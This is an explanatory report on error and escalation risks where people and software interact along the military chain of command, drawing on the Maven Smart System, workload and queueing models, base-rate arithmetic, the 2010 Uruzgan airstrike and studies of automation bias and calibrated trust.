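# Error and escalation risks from human-machine interactions along the military chain of command

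## The chain of command and where people now work with machines

An armed force works through a chain of command, the line of authority along which orders go down and reports go up. Political leaders are at the top and units in the field are at the bottom. Each level between them is an echelon, such as a battalion, a regional command or a national headquarters. The people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs forces are usually called command and control. Machines have long been part of this, mostly to carry messages and, in air defence, to do calculations. Since about 2017, software has also begun to sort and interpret information at almost every echelon. A single decision to fire may now depend on a couple of dozen human-machine interactions, points at which a person gives input to a machine, reads its output or approves what it proposes.

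Military writers also divide war into levels. A single engagement is tactical, a campaign of many engagements is operational, and the national decisions on war and peace that the campaign serves are strategic. The levels are less distinct in practice, because a tactical act can have strategic consequences. For example, a rocket battery might destroy a missile launcher that belongs to the enemy's nuclear force, and its crew might have no way of knowing that.

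A conflict escalates when its scope or intensity increases, and an attack on the same launcher could cause this in three ways. The escalation is accidental if a mistyped coordinate sends the rockets into a neighbouring country's border post, which nobody meant to strike. It is inadvertent if the rockets hit the launcher as planned, but the commander took it for an ordinary one and the enemy's leaders conclude that someone has begun to hunt their nuclear weapons. In that case the commander intended the strike but did not foresee its effect on the adversary. The escalation is deliberate if the commander knew what the launcher was and struck it to frighten those leaders. Misidentified targets are harder to classify. If a crew destroys a bus because software labelled it a launcher, the result could be called inadvertent because the crew meant to fire, but accidental seems the better word because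 nobody meant to hit a bus.

The kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. Staffs along it use decision support systems, software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or recommends actions, for a human decision-maker. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, group these systems by function. Some describe what sensors have recorded, some predict an adversary's next move or infer a suspect's rank in an organisation from his contacts, and some prescribe a course of action. A tactical system might suggest a weapon for a given target, an operational one might find and rank targets, and a strategic one might simulate an adversary's response. As of September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues could find few details of strategic uses; most reported cases were operational or tactical. They are also wary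 of the word "support", because in many instances the software appears to diminish the human role.

### One launcher, from sensor to strike

The following strike is hypothetical. Real procedures differ between countries, and staffs often go back and repeat steps. A brigade flies a drone over a wood where intelligence officers suspect there is a mobile missile launcher. A corps staff assembles the file on the target, a joint headquarters above the corps approves the strike, and a rocket battery fires.

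| Step | What people do with machines | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A drone operator steers the camera. An image analyst reads the software's label, "launcher", and confirms it. | 3 |
| Data fusion | Another analyst calls up a radar image and a radio intercept from the same place, reads the combined picture, and accepts that all of it concerns one vehicle. | 3 |
| Summary | An intelligence officer asks a language model for a summary, reads it, and releases it to the targeting staff. | 3 |
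| Nomination | A targeting officer reads the summary and enters the vehicle on the list of proposed targets. | 2 |
| Estimate of civilian harm | A specialist enters a weapon and an aim point, then reads the software's estimate. | 2 |
| Approval | A legal adviser reads the file on screen, and so does a policy adviser. The commander reads it and enters an approval. | 4 |
| Choice of weapon | A fires officer, who assigns artillery and aircraft to targets, reads a ranked list of options and picks the rocket battery. The crew reads the order on its own terminal and confirms it. | 4 |
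| Damage assessment | The drone operator steers the camera back. The image analyst reads the picture and enters "destroyed". | 3 |

That makes 24 interactions among eleven people, if the battery's crew counts as one. The total would be a handful if only formal sign-offs counted and hundreds if every mouse click did, so the proportions matter more. The commander's approval is one of the 24, and thirteen others come before the file reaches the approval stage. By then other people, working with other machines, have settled that the object is a launcher, that three sensors recorded the same object, and which facts the summary leaves out. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, and they argue that the long international debate about autonomous weapons has drawn attention to the end of the process and away from everything before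 it.

The table also doesn't show how the steps depend on one another. The specialist's estimate of civilian harm is based on a particular weapon, but a different officer picks the weapon two steps later. If the battery has only a larger warhead left, someone has to notice that the estimate no longer applies.

Pairing a legal adviser with a policy adviser is a British practice. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, UK doctrine has the legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike the target and the policy adviser consider whether they should. The policy adviser has no fixed rule to follow, and a lawful strike may still wreck ceasefire talks. Both advisers work from a file that software helped to write.

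American units have already linked much of this sequence in training. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how a US Army corps detected mock enemy equipment in North Carolina and Nevada. The corps sent targets to the computers of an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds there. It also passed a track through an air operations centre to a B-52, which dropped live bombs at Fort Liberty in North Carolina. The staff showed it could complete the Sensitive Target Approval and Review, a procedure for strikes that need more senior approval, within two hours.

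### Why the count grows

Twenty-four is the count for one target on one line of work. Once people, sensors and programs share a network, the number of possible links rises much faster than the number of nodes. Each of n nodes can pair with n − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting every pair twice:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten nodes have 45 possible links and a hundred have 4,950. A strict hierarchy, in which everyone below the top reports to exactly one superior, uses only n − 1 of them, or 9 and 99. Real forces fall in between. The formula gives the maximum number of links but is a poor guide to traffic, because a link may go unused all day.

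Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka once presented that ceiling as an advantage. In 1998 they set out the idea of network-centric warfare, which shaped American planning around 2000. They argued that forces with a common picture of the battlefield would decide faster and coordinate among themselves. This came close to mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. Cebrowski and Garstka borrowed a rule of thumb from the computer industry that a network's power grows with the square of the number of its nodes, which is the formula above with the small terms left out. The rule assumes that each further link is worth having, but in a headquarters a link's value depends on whether anyone can check what arrives over it.

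For years the equipment could not support the idea, because many sensors produced data in formats that other systems could not read. Analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Since 2019 the Pentagon has pursued the same aim under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control, later adding "Combined" to the name to include allies. The work is unfinished. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide the work and had yet to track progress towards concrete goals.

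The Pentagon has a shared platform, the Maven Smart System. Each database or sensor needs one connection to the platform instead of a separate connection to every other system, which saves a great deal of tedious work. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems. But users with the right permissions can also read what distant staffs have posted, so many pairs of nodes that were never directly connected can now exchange information.

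New nodes now take little effort to add, too. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications inside Maven in the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). One of them summarised diplomatic cables that might affect basing or overflight. About half remained in use, and some of the command's data feeds now appear on the dashboard of the commander who runs operations in the Middle East. These claims all come from one official's interview with another outlet, and nobody has independently checked the number. Even if the true number were half that, a logistics staff would have given other people a dozen or more new outputs to read within two weeks.

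Fewer people may be doing the reading. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000, according to an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps, the formation that did most to develop Maven. The workload per person surely did not rise a hundredfold, because software took over much of the fetching and copying. Exercises are also less demanding than war. Some designers want to remove people from routine exchanges. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI for NATO's Maven task force, told SIGNAL Media, in *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, that machines have to communicate directly with one another and that people should step in only when they must. Under that design, the number of human-machine interactions could fall while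 the number of links between machines keeps rising.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label drone video by machine. By 2019 American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main partner. *Building the Tech Coalition*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits front-line users in the 18th Airborne Corps and a group of technology companies with developing the Maven platform during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. According to the Department of War, the exercise series started in 2020 as a tabletop game in the basement of the corps' headquarters.

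*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is one of the fullest public descriptions of the system. Users work on a map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepts, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects the box, compares nearby aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. One person at one screen thus does work that spans several rows of the table above.

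Language models, added later, answer questions about the battlefield, draft courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. At the time of CSIS's account, the model was Anthropic's Claude, but the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 and is bringing in other suppliers, so the model may change even though users see the same interface. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets.

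The case for the platform is serious. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that staffs used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If Maven cuts even part of that collection time, staffs gain time to think. Command policy, not the software, determines whether they use it to check each target or to process more targets.

The published user numbers come from officials and Palantir, and it is unclear from any of them whether a "user" logs in daily or merely has an account. In May 2024 a contract worth up to $480 million opened the platform to the Joint Staff and five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function. Shannon Clark of Palantir said then that users would range from analysts on remote island chains to the Pentagon's leadership (Defense News, *Palantir wins contract to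 expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). CSIS gives more than 20,000 users for May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. These figures imply that the number of users doubled about every six months until January and about every eight months after that. Palantir's technology chief had told Congress in 2024 that there were already "tens of thousands" of users, which is hard to reconcile with that growth.

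Maven's spread across echelons matters more for the chain of command than its total use. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command used Maven by March 2026. That month, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, with a settled place in the budget, by the end of September, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. The order fitted the Pentagon's wider AI strategy of the same year. On 1 October, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon. Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) quotes the official message, which describes a platform that integrates "strategic, operational, and tactical data".

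Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, adds that about 5,500 Marines had used Maven in one month that summer, only a few per cent of the service. The Corps has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so the platform now handles both targets and the routine reports that go up the chain.

The Maven Smart System has reached units far from any front. In June 2026, Army instructors spent a week in Puerto Rico with a regional support group that was giving up its older server-based system, and trained twelve soldiers as the group's core data staff. *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, lists a six-hour basic operators' course and a two-hour overview for senior leaders.

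Outsiders may find the next stage harder to follow. Feinberg had moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, which has since been renamed the SIO and given a redesigned website on President Trump's orders. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), experts urged the Pentagon to publish as much about the SIO as it did about its predecessor.

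### Systems outside the United States

NATO runs its own version of Maven. Its operational headquarters, Allied Command Operations, committed to the platform in April 2025. The system reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared to run on NATO's classified network for missions as well as exercises, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). SIGNAL Media reports more than 10,000 users. NATO keeps the data on its own servers, and member states can attach conditions to the data they supply. For example, if a state marks an image "not for targeting", the software keeps that image out of the targeting screens.

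France and Germany have long had doubts about depending on an American company for command systems, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have chosen to use Palantir's products, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, a Polish article that relays reporting by The Times.

Ukraine's forces built Delta, an online map that combines reports from drones, satellites and troops. The government formally adopted it in February 2023. Ukrainian gunners also use lighter mapping applications on tablets. Israel's army has reportedly used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets in Gaza, and another called Lavender to mark people as targets.

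Since about 2021 the People's Liberation Army has discussed "multi-domain precision warfare", which uses networks, large data sets and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces so that Chinese units can strike them. The concept closely resembles the American one. China is the hardest case to describe because public evidence on its practice consists largely of doctrine, purchase notices and exhibition displays. Outsiders cannot tell from these how many Chinese headquarters run such software daily, or how far their officers trust it.

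## More data than staff can check

Information overload occurs when more information arrives than people can assess in the time they have. Armed forces had this problem long before they had language models. Shanker and Richtel (2011), in *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly*, reported that the amount of intelligence from drones and other surveillance technology had risen by 1,600 per cent since September 2001. The US Air Force was reviewing about 1,000 hours of video a day, which would fill 84 twelve-hour shifts if each analyst watched one feed at normal speed. A lieutenant whom Shanker and Richtel interviewed at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia watched ten overhead screens, followed up to 30 chats and listened to the pilot of a spy plane, all at the same time.

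### Workload and situation awareness

Psychologists often plot performance against workload as an inverted U. People with almost nothing to do get bored and miss things, people with a moderate load do best, and beyond some point each added task makes performance worse. The curve is named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who published an experiment on mice in 1908. The mice had to tell a light box from a dark one and received an electric shock when they chose wrongly. On the harder versions of the task, they learned fastest when the shocks were moderate.

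That setting is very different from a headquarters, and later writers put workload on the horizontal axis. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, apply the adapted curve to military networks but concede that its peak is hard to locate. The peak shifts with the task, the level of automation, the pace of events, and the operator's training and experience. The curve therefore gives a planner reason to expect that some number of video feeds is too many for a captain, but the planner can't use it to work out how many to provide.

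People lose situation awareness beyond that point. Researchers usually divide it into three levels. An analyst first has to perceive what is there, for example three vehicles on a road at night. She then has to comprehend it (these are families travelling together for safety) and finally project what will happen next (they will stay on the road and drive past the soldiers). Awareness is hard to measure because experimenters who interrupt a simulation to ask questions may disturb the performance they want to study, and people's ratings of their own awareness are not very informative. Researchers also disagree about how closely awareness correlates with performance.

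Too much information can cause failures at any of the three levels. In US Army tests in Orlando, soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often failed to see targets right around them, which is a failure of perception. Comprehension failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, when a valve stuck open and hundreds of alarms went off in a short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operators coped by concentrating on several wrong explanations and ignoring some of the readings that contradicted them. They also had no instrument that showed the level of coolant in the reactor core, which they needed to know.

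The operators dropped some information and kept what fitted the explanation they already had. In a headquarters that expects an attack, the information kept this way would be evidence of an attack.

### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain used a simulation of future Tomahawk cruise missiles to test how many an operator could supervise before reaching saturation. The operators stepped in only to change the missiles' plans. Each had 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and new targets appeared every four minutes at the slow tempo and every two minutes at the fast one. Each of the six conditions had 13 or 14 observations. At both tempos, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, and operators with 16 had no spare time left.

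Cummings and colleagues present this as the Yerkes-Dodson curve in practice, which goes a little too far. The experiment found that performance fell when operators had too much to do, but it had no condition in which they had too little to do. The results would fit just as well with performance that stays level and then drops sharply. The groups were also small.

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the experiment with the same task and new operators. Cummings and colleagues point instead to studies of air traffic controllers, whose performance also declined significantly beyond 16 aircraft. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* repeats 16 as the limit for simple tasks but acknowledges a lack of research on spacecraft themselves. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* notes that many experiments have measured how many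 drones one person can control in a particular setting, but few models predict the number for a new setting. Assuming a fixed human limit of 16 is therefore a poor basis for staffing a targeting cell.

A common formula for such predictions is fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it requires attention:

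$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

If a drone can fly for nine minutes on its own and then needs one minute of work, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can handle, is (9 + 1) / 1, or ten. This calculation leaves out the time the operator takes to switch between drones and the delays when several need attention at once. Lecture slides from MIT list three kinds of waiting: the time to understand and solve a drone's problem, the time a drone waits while the operator deals with others, and the time before the operator responds to a new situation.

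In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to the model, which lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. Lost situation awareness was the main source of delay. Even when the operator handled only exceptions and automation did the rest, capacity fell by 36 per cent. The larger cut would reduce the ten drones in the example to about three, and the smaller one to about six. A staff officer who turns from one target file to another probably loses time in a similar way, because he has to work out what has changed since he last looked.

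### A queue at one desk

Much review work in a headquarters resembles a queue. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a drone operator's work the same way, as a flow of tasks through a system.

Suppose that one officer reviews proposed targets and can clear 12 an hour, or one every five minutes on average. Targets arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. Let λ be the number that arrive per hour and W the average time in hours from a target's arrival to its clearance. On average, a new target finds λW others already there, because that many arrive during the time a target spends at the desk. The officer needs a twelfth of an hour for each of them and for the new one:

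$$W = \frac{\lambda W + 1}{12}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{1}{12 - \lambda}$$

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the officer is busy | Average time to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |
| 12 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 11 an hour, the work grows by just over a third, but the delay quadruples. The last row shows that an officer who can clear 12 an hour cannot keep up with 12 arrivals an hour. Arrivals are uneven, and the officer cannot use the idle minutes in a quiet spell to catch up after a busy one.

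The delays also add up along the chain of command. A file would take three hours on average to pass through three such desks in a row, each receiving 11 files an hour. The 18th Airborne Corps had completed its whole approval procedure for sensitive targets in two hours.

The formula's main assumptions are that review times vary widely and that arrivals are independent of one another. If every review took exactly five minutes, waits would be shorter, but the officer could still review only 12 targets an hour. Military arrivals probably aren't independent, because sudden bursts follow long quiet periods, and this would make waits longer. If 20 targets arrive in one hour, 8 are left at the end of it. Even if arrivals then drop back to 8 an hour, the officer needs about two more hours to clear the backlog.

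Real officers also speed up as the pile grows. With 11 arrivals an hour, an officer who spends four minutes on each target instead of five can clear 15 an hour, and the average delay falls from 60 minutes to 15. This makes it very tempting to rush, and everyone up the chain can see the delay but not the shorter checks.

Investigators found a similar problem after a later American strike at El Buur in Somalia. The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2*, a redacted military record, attributes the difference between an early assessment and an updated one mainly to time. The later reviewers could replay the video methodically, while the earlier team felt pressure to report quickly. The investigator recommended that senior analysts remind their teams before each shift that accuracy matters more than speed.

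### Why most alerts can be false

A detector that picks out suspicious vehicles would shorten the queue, but its alerts are less reliable than its accuracy suggests. Suppose that a region has 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. The detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers, or 9.5 on average. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990 vehicles, or about 100. The share of alerts that are correct is therefore:

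$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 99.9} \approx 0.09$$

About nine alerts in a hundred concern a launcher, and the rest concern lorries, buses and farm machinery. This is called the base-rate problem because it arises when the target is rare compared with the other objects being checked, so that even a small error rate on those objects produces more false alerts than correct ones.

Even if the detector found every launcher, still only about 9 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 49 per cent. The setting matters just as much. At an enemy base with 100 vehicles, 10 of them launchers, about 91 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be correct. A unit that had tested it there would overestimate how often its alerts would be correct on a public road.

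Staffs can also require a second sensor to agree. If the second sensor had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, about 90 per cent of the vehicles flagged by both would be launchers. But a logging truck with a long tube-shaped load may well fool both sensors, in which case their agreement is very weak evidence that the vehicle is a launcher.

The detector is still useful. At five minutes each, a person would need about 833 hours to check 10,000 vehicles, but about nine hours to check the 109 that the detector flags. The danger is that someone who thinks of the detector as "95 per cent accurate" reads an alert as 95 per cent certain and skips checking the flagged vehicles.

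### The Uruzgan airstrike

A US airstrike that killed civilians in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 has become the standard example of information overload in war. The operation used cameras, radios and chat programs, but no AI. Major General Timothy McHale led the official investigation, and the Pentagon released its file in 2011, according to the catalogue entry for the Department of Defense's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). The file runs to about 2,000 pages and includes a transcript of the drone crew's conversation. The geographer Derek Gregory used the file to reconstruct the night in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

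A Special Forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed before dawn near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. A gunship's crew noticed vehicles a few kilometres to the north, and when the gunship ran low on fuel, a Predator drone took over watching them. Image analysts in Florida watched the drone's video and sent their interpretations by chat to its crew in Nevada. The crew spoke by radio to an air controller beside the ground commander, but the analysts had no direct line to the controller.

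At 05:36 the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The crew's camera operator swore and said he doubted it. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not a rifle, then told the controller there were two "possible" children. The word "possible" did not appear in the analysts' messages as an intelligence sergeant later read them into the record. About two hours later, the crew described the children as early teenagers, and the analysts then revised their count to a single adolescent. The controller answered that a twelve-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

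Shortly before seven, two jets flew over and the vehicles turned west. The lead analyst wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the troops to be moving round to attack them from the side. A crew member replied that it was too soon to tell. Nobody passed her assessment to the controller.

Two headquarters had the same video. At Kandahar it was on a giant screen, but the night duty officer had been in the post for three weeks, and the log has no entries for two hours after 05:36. At Bagram, the next echelon up, a colonel looked at the video and concluded that the vehicles were getting closer to the troops. He admitted to investigators that he had missed an icon in the corner of the picture that showed which way the vehicles were heading.

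The day shift at Kandahar did better. Soon after eight, a military lawyer asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and a sergeant measured 12.8 kilometres on a map. The lawyer advised that there were no grounds for an airstrike, and the headquarters decided to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The ground commander never heard of this plan. Reaching him would have required Kandahar to send a chat message to Nevada, the pilot to radio the controller, and then the commander to switch on a satellite phone. He maintains he told Kandahar that he was about to clear an attack. The officer on duty there was adamant that the headquarters would have stopped it, and the records that might settle the matter are missing.

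At 08:46 two other helicopters destroyed the vehicles on the ground commander's authority. More than 30 civilians had been travelling in them. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, reports that village elders named 23 dead, while the US military counted 15 or 16. Holder puts the vehicles 21 kilometres from the village when the helicopters struck, but one of McHale's investigators put the distance at 15 kilometres.

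McHale blamed inaccurate reporting by the crew and poorly functioning command posts that had failed to analyse the situation. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) states more starkly that the crew led the ground commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The transcript is less clear-cut, because the ground commander's controller did hear about children, in a weakened form. He never heard the analysts' judgement that the vehicles were leaving.

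Overload is a less certain explanation than the fame of this case suggests. The military's public summary lists failings in training, communication and decision-making, and a US Air Force statement (2010) adds experience levels. The word "overload" came later, from officials who spoke to Shanker and Richtel. They said the crew had to monitor video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges, and one senior officer said anonymously that slowing down would have prevented the deaths. Holder argues instead that the crew had already decided a strike was desirable and looked through every scene for grounds that would satisfy the rules of engagement, without knowingly misdescribing anyone.

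The transcript supports Holder on the children. The crew read the message aloud, argued about it and relayed a weaker version within about two minutes. They also had time to think, because the vehicles later stood still for half an hour or more while the passengers made repairs. The crew spent part of that time discussing where a mortar might be hidden. Overload may still have made things worse, since busy people have less chance to question an explanation once they have settled on one, as at Three Mile Island, but it is not enough to explain why the crew chose the explanation they did.

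Better video would not have helped much either. The National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014) states the basic principle of decision analysis that information is not worth gathering if the decision-maker would make the same choice whatever it revealed. Hours of video were worth very little to the crew because they drew the same conclusion whether or not they saw a rifle. When they thought they saw one, they counted it as evidence of hostility, and when they saw none, they supposed that the passengers had left their weapons in the vehicles.

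### Filters and summaries as a remedy

Many designers hope to solve overload by having software screen the data first, which could save a great deal of time. If 16 targets an hour reach an officer who can check 12, the backlog keeps growing. A filter that removes half of them cuts the average delay to 15 minutes. Software could also have helped at Uruzgan. If a program had displayed the distance between the vehicles and the troops, and whether it was growing, staff would have had the answer to the lawyer's question an hour before he asked it. The calculation is simple geometry, and every echelon could have seen the same number on its screen.

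But a filter also makes some errors harder to find. Staff can see a backlog, but they get no alert when the detector misses a launcher. In the example above, the detector leaves 9,891 vehicles unflagged, which include an average of 0.5 launchers. Spot checks would be nearly useless, because staff would have to examine about 20,000 unflagged vehicles for each missed launcher they found. At a hundred checks a day, they would find one about every 200 days.

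Summaries can also omit relevant information. A summary of the Florida analysts' messages might have kept the adult men and the possible rifle but dropped the remark about flanking, since it was one opinion that the crew had already disputed. The reader could discover the omission only by opening the original, which would use up the time the summary saved. An officer could instead read every summary and check one original in five. If an original takes ten minutes to read and a summary takes one, this would reduce the average reading time to three minutes per item but leave four originals in five unread.

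Military users noticed this trade-off twenty years ago. Cummings and colleagues describe preliminary tests of two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One showed detailed information with light filtering, and users found it too much work. The other showed the same information graphically and used an algorithm to narrow the options, but users said it lacked the detail they needed to understand the problem fully.

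The National Research Council observes that overloaded team members tend to say so, which lets colleagues step in, whereas many failures of automated systems come from a lack of communication about what the systems are doing. A tired analyst may admit that she has skipped half the messages, but a language model can leave out the same half and still produce a fluent summary with no sign that anything is missing.

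Recent trials with military staffs have tested these worries only loosely. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. The participants used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. In a war game about the Pacific, one team asked it for an initial plan and got one that ignored resource limits. The players noticed this only after thirty minutes, and even then one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." This is a plain case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking.

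The other exercise bears more directly on omissions. Officers had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their proposals left out Taiwan throughout the event, and Donovan's responses did not mention it. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about what lies outside their data, which is much more than one exercise can show. Taiwan surely appears many times in the model's training data, and a direct request for missing considerations might have produced it. The exercise better supports the narrower conclusion that a tool working from the staff's own papers may well miss the same things the staff miss.

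Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time, and newer models may well handle resource limits better. The exercises also didn't measure overload. To do that, researchers would have to give comparable staffs the same stream of reports, including some planted important items, and count how many each staff missed with and without the software. Wilcox and Metcalf mention that earlier experiments with Army staff officers had found language models unreliable at calculation and at reasoning about geography. Several people got distance and direction wrong at Uruzgan, but a language model would have been a poor choice for working them out.

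Filtering may also help some levels of the chain of command more than others. Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* discusses the US Army's new command network, which a division's artillery tried out in a demonstration called Ivy Sting. New software arrived on a Sunday night, and soldiers trained on it on Monday and used it live that afternoon. They belonged to an organisation with whole sections that turn information into understanding. Even a division can struggle, though. The US Army's *Data Overload in an Age of Transformation*, about the 101st Airborne Division, lists how the operations floor handles data overload among the things the division's headquarters has to change.

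A company commander has no staff sections to check incoming data. In a war like Ukraine's, his display may combine video from his own small drones with reconnaissance from higher echelons, and he has to make sense of it while leading his soldiers in a fight.

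## When people trust a wrong machine or misread a right one

That company commander also has to decide how much to trust his display. Suppose software marks a vehicle as an enemy launcher. If the vehicle is a bus and he fires because of the mark, he makes an error of commission. If the software misses a real launcher and he doesn't look for one because his screen shows nothing, he makes an error of omission. Both are forms of automation bias. He could also dismiss a correct mark because he distrusts software in general. This is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. Or he could trust the software but misread the map, which can kill just as many people even though it involves neither bias.

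Military writers have paid more attention to automation bias than to aversion to automation. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) connect this with psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were the same. A commander who ignores a correct warning may therefore attract less criticism than one who acts on a false warning.

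### Complacency and calibrated trust

People tend to check a machine less after it has been right for a long time, and a more reliable machine can make this complacency worse. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

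Complacency can cancel out an improvement in a program's accuracy if the operator starts catching a much smaller share of its errors. Suppose that a program misidentifies 5 targets in 100 and its operator catches four of the five errors, so one gets through. An upgrade cuts the program's errors to 2 in 100, but the operator now checks so little that she catches only one error in five. On average, 1.6 errors per 100 targets then get through, more than before the upgrade. If she caught more than half of the program's errors, the upgrade would still be an improvement.

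Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its accuracy in the present setting justifies. Suppose that an operator and a program both classify aircraft as friendly or enemy. The operator is right 80 per cent of the time, the program is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the program is:

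$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

If the operator can't find out anything more, she should follow the program. She will still be wrong in about three disagreements out of ten, and an inquiry into one of those cases might well accuse her of automation bias. A single bad outcome is therefore poor evidence that someone trusted a machine too much.

If the program's accuracy falls to 70 per cent over unfamiliar terrain, it will be right in only about 37 per cent of disagreements, and she should keep her own answer. But she may not know that its accuracy has fallen, because the screen may look the same as before.

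### Approving a shot or stopping one

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, describes Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. Cummings and colleagues call the first management by consent and the second management by exception.

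The difference between semi-automatic and automatic mode matters most when the operator does nothing. If she is confused or busy on the radio, a battery in automatic mode will still fire, while one in semi-automatic mode won't. Hawley accepts that defence against ballistic missiles needs a high level of automation, because the process is too complex and fast for people to take part directly. But he criticizes Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing and giving operators few points at which to influence it.

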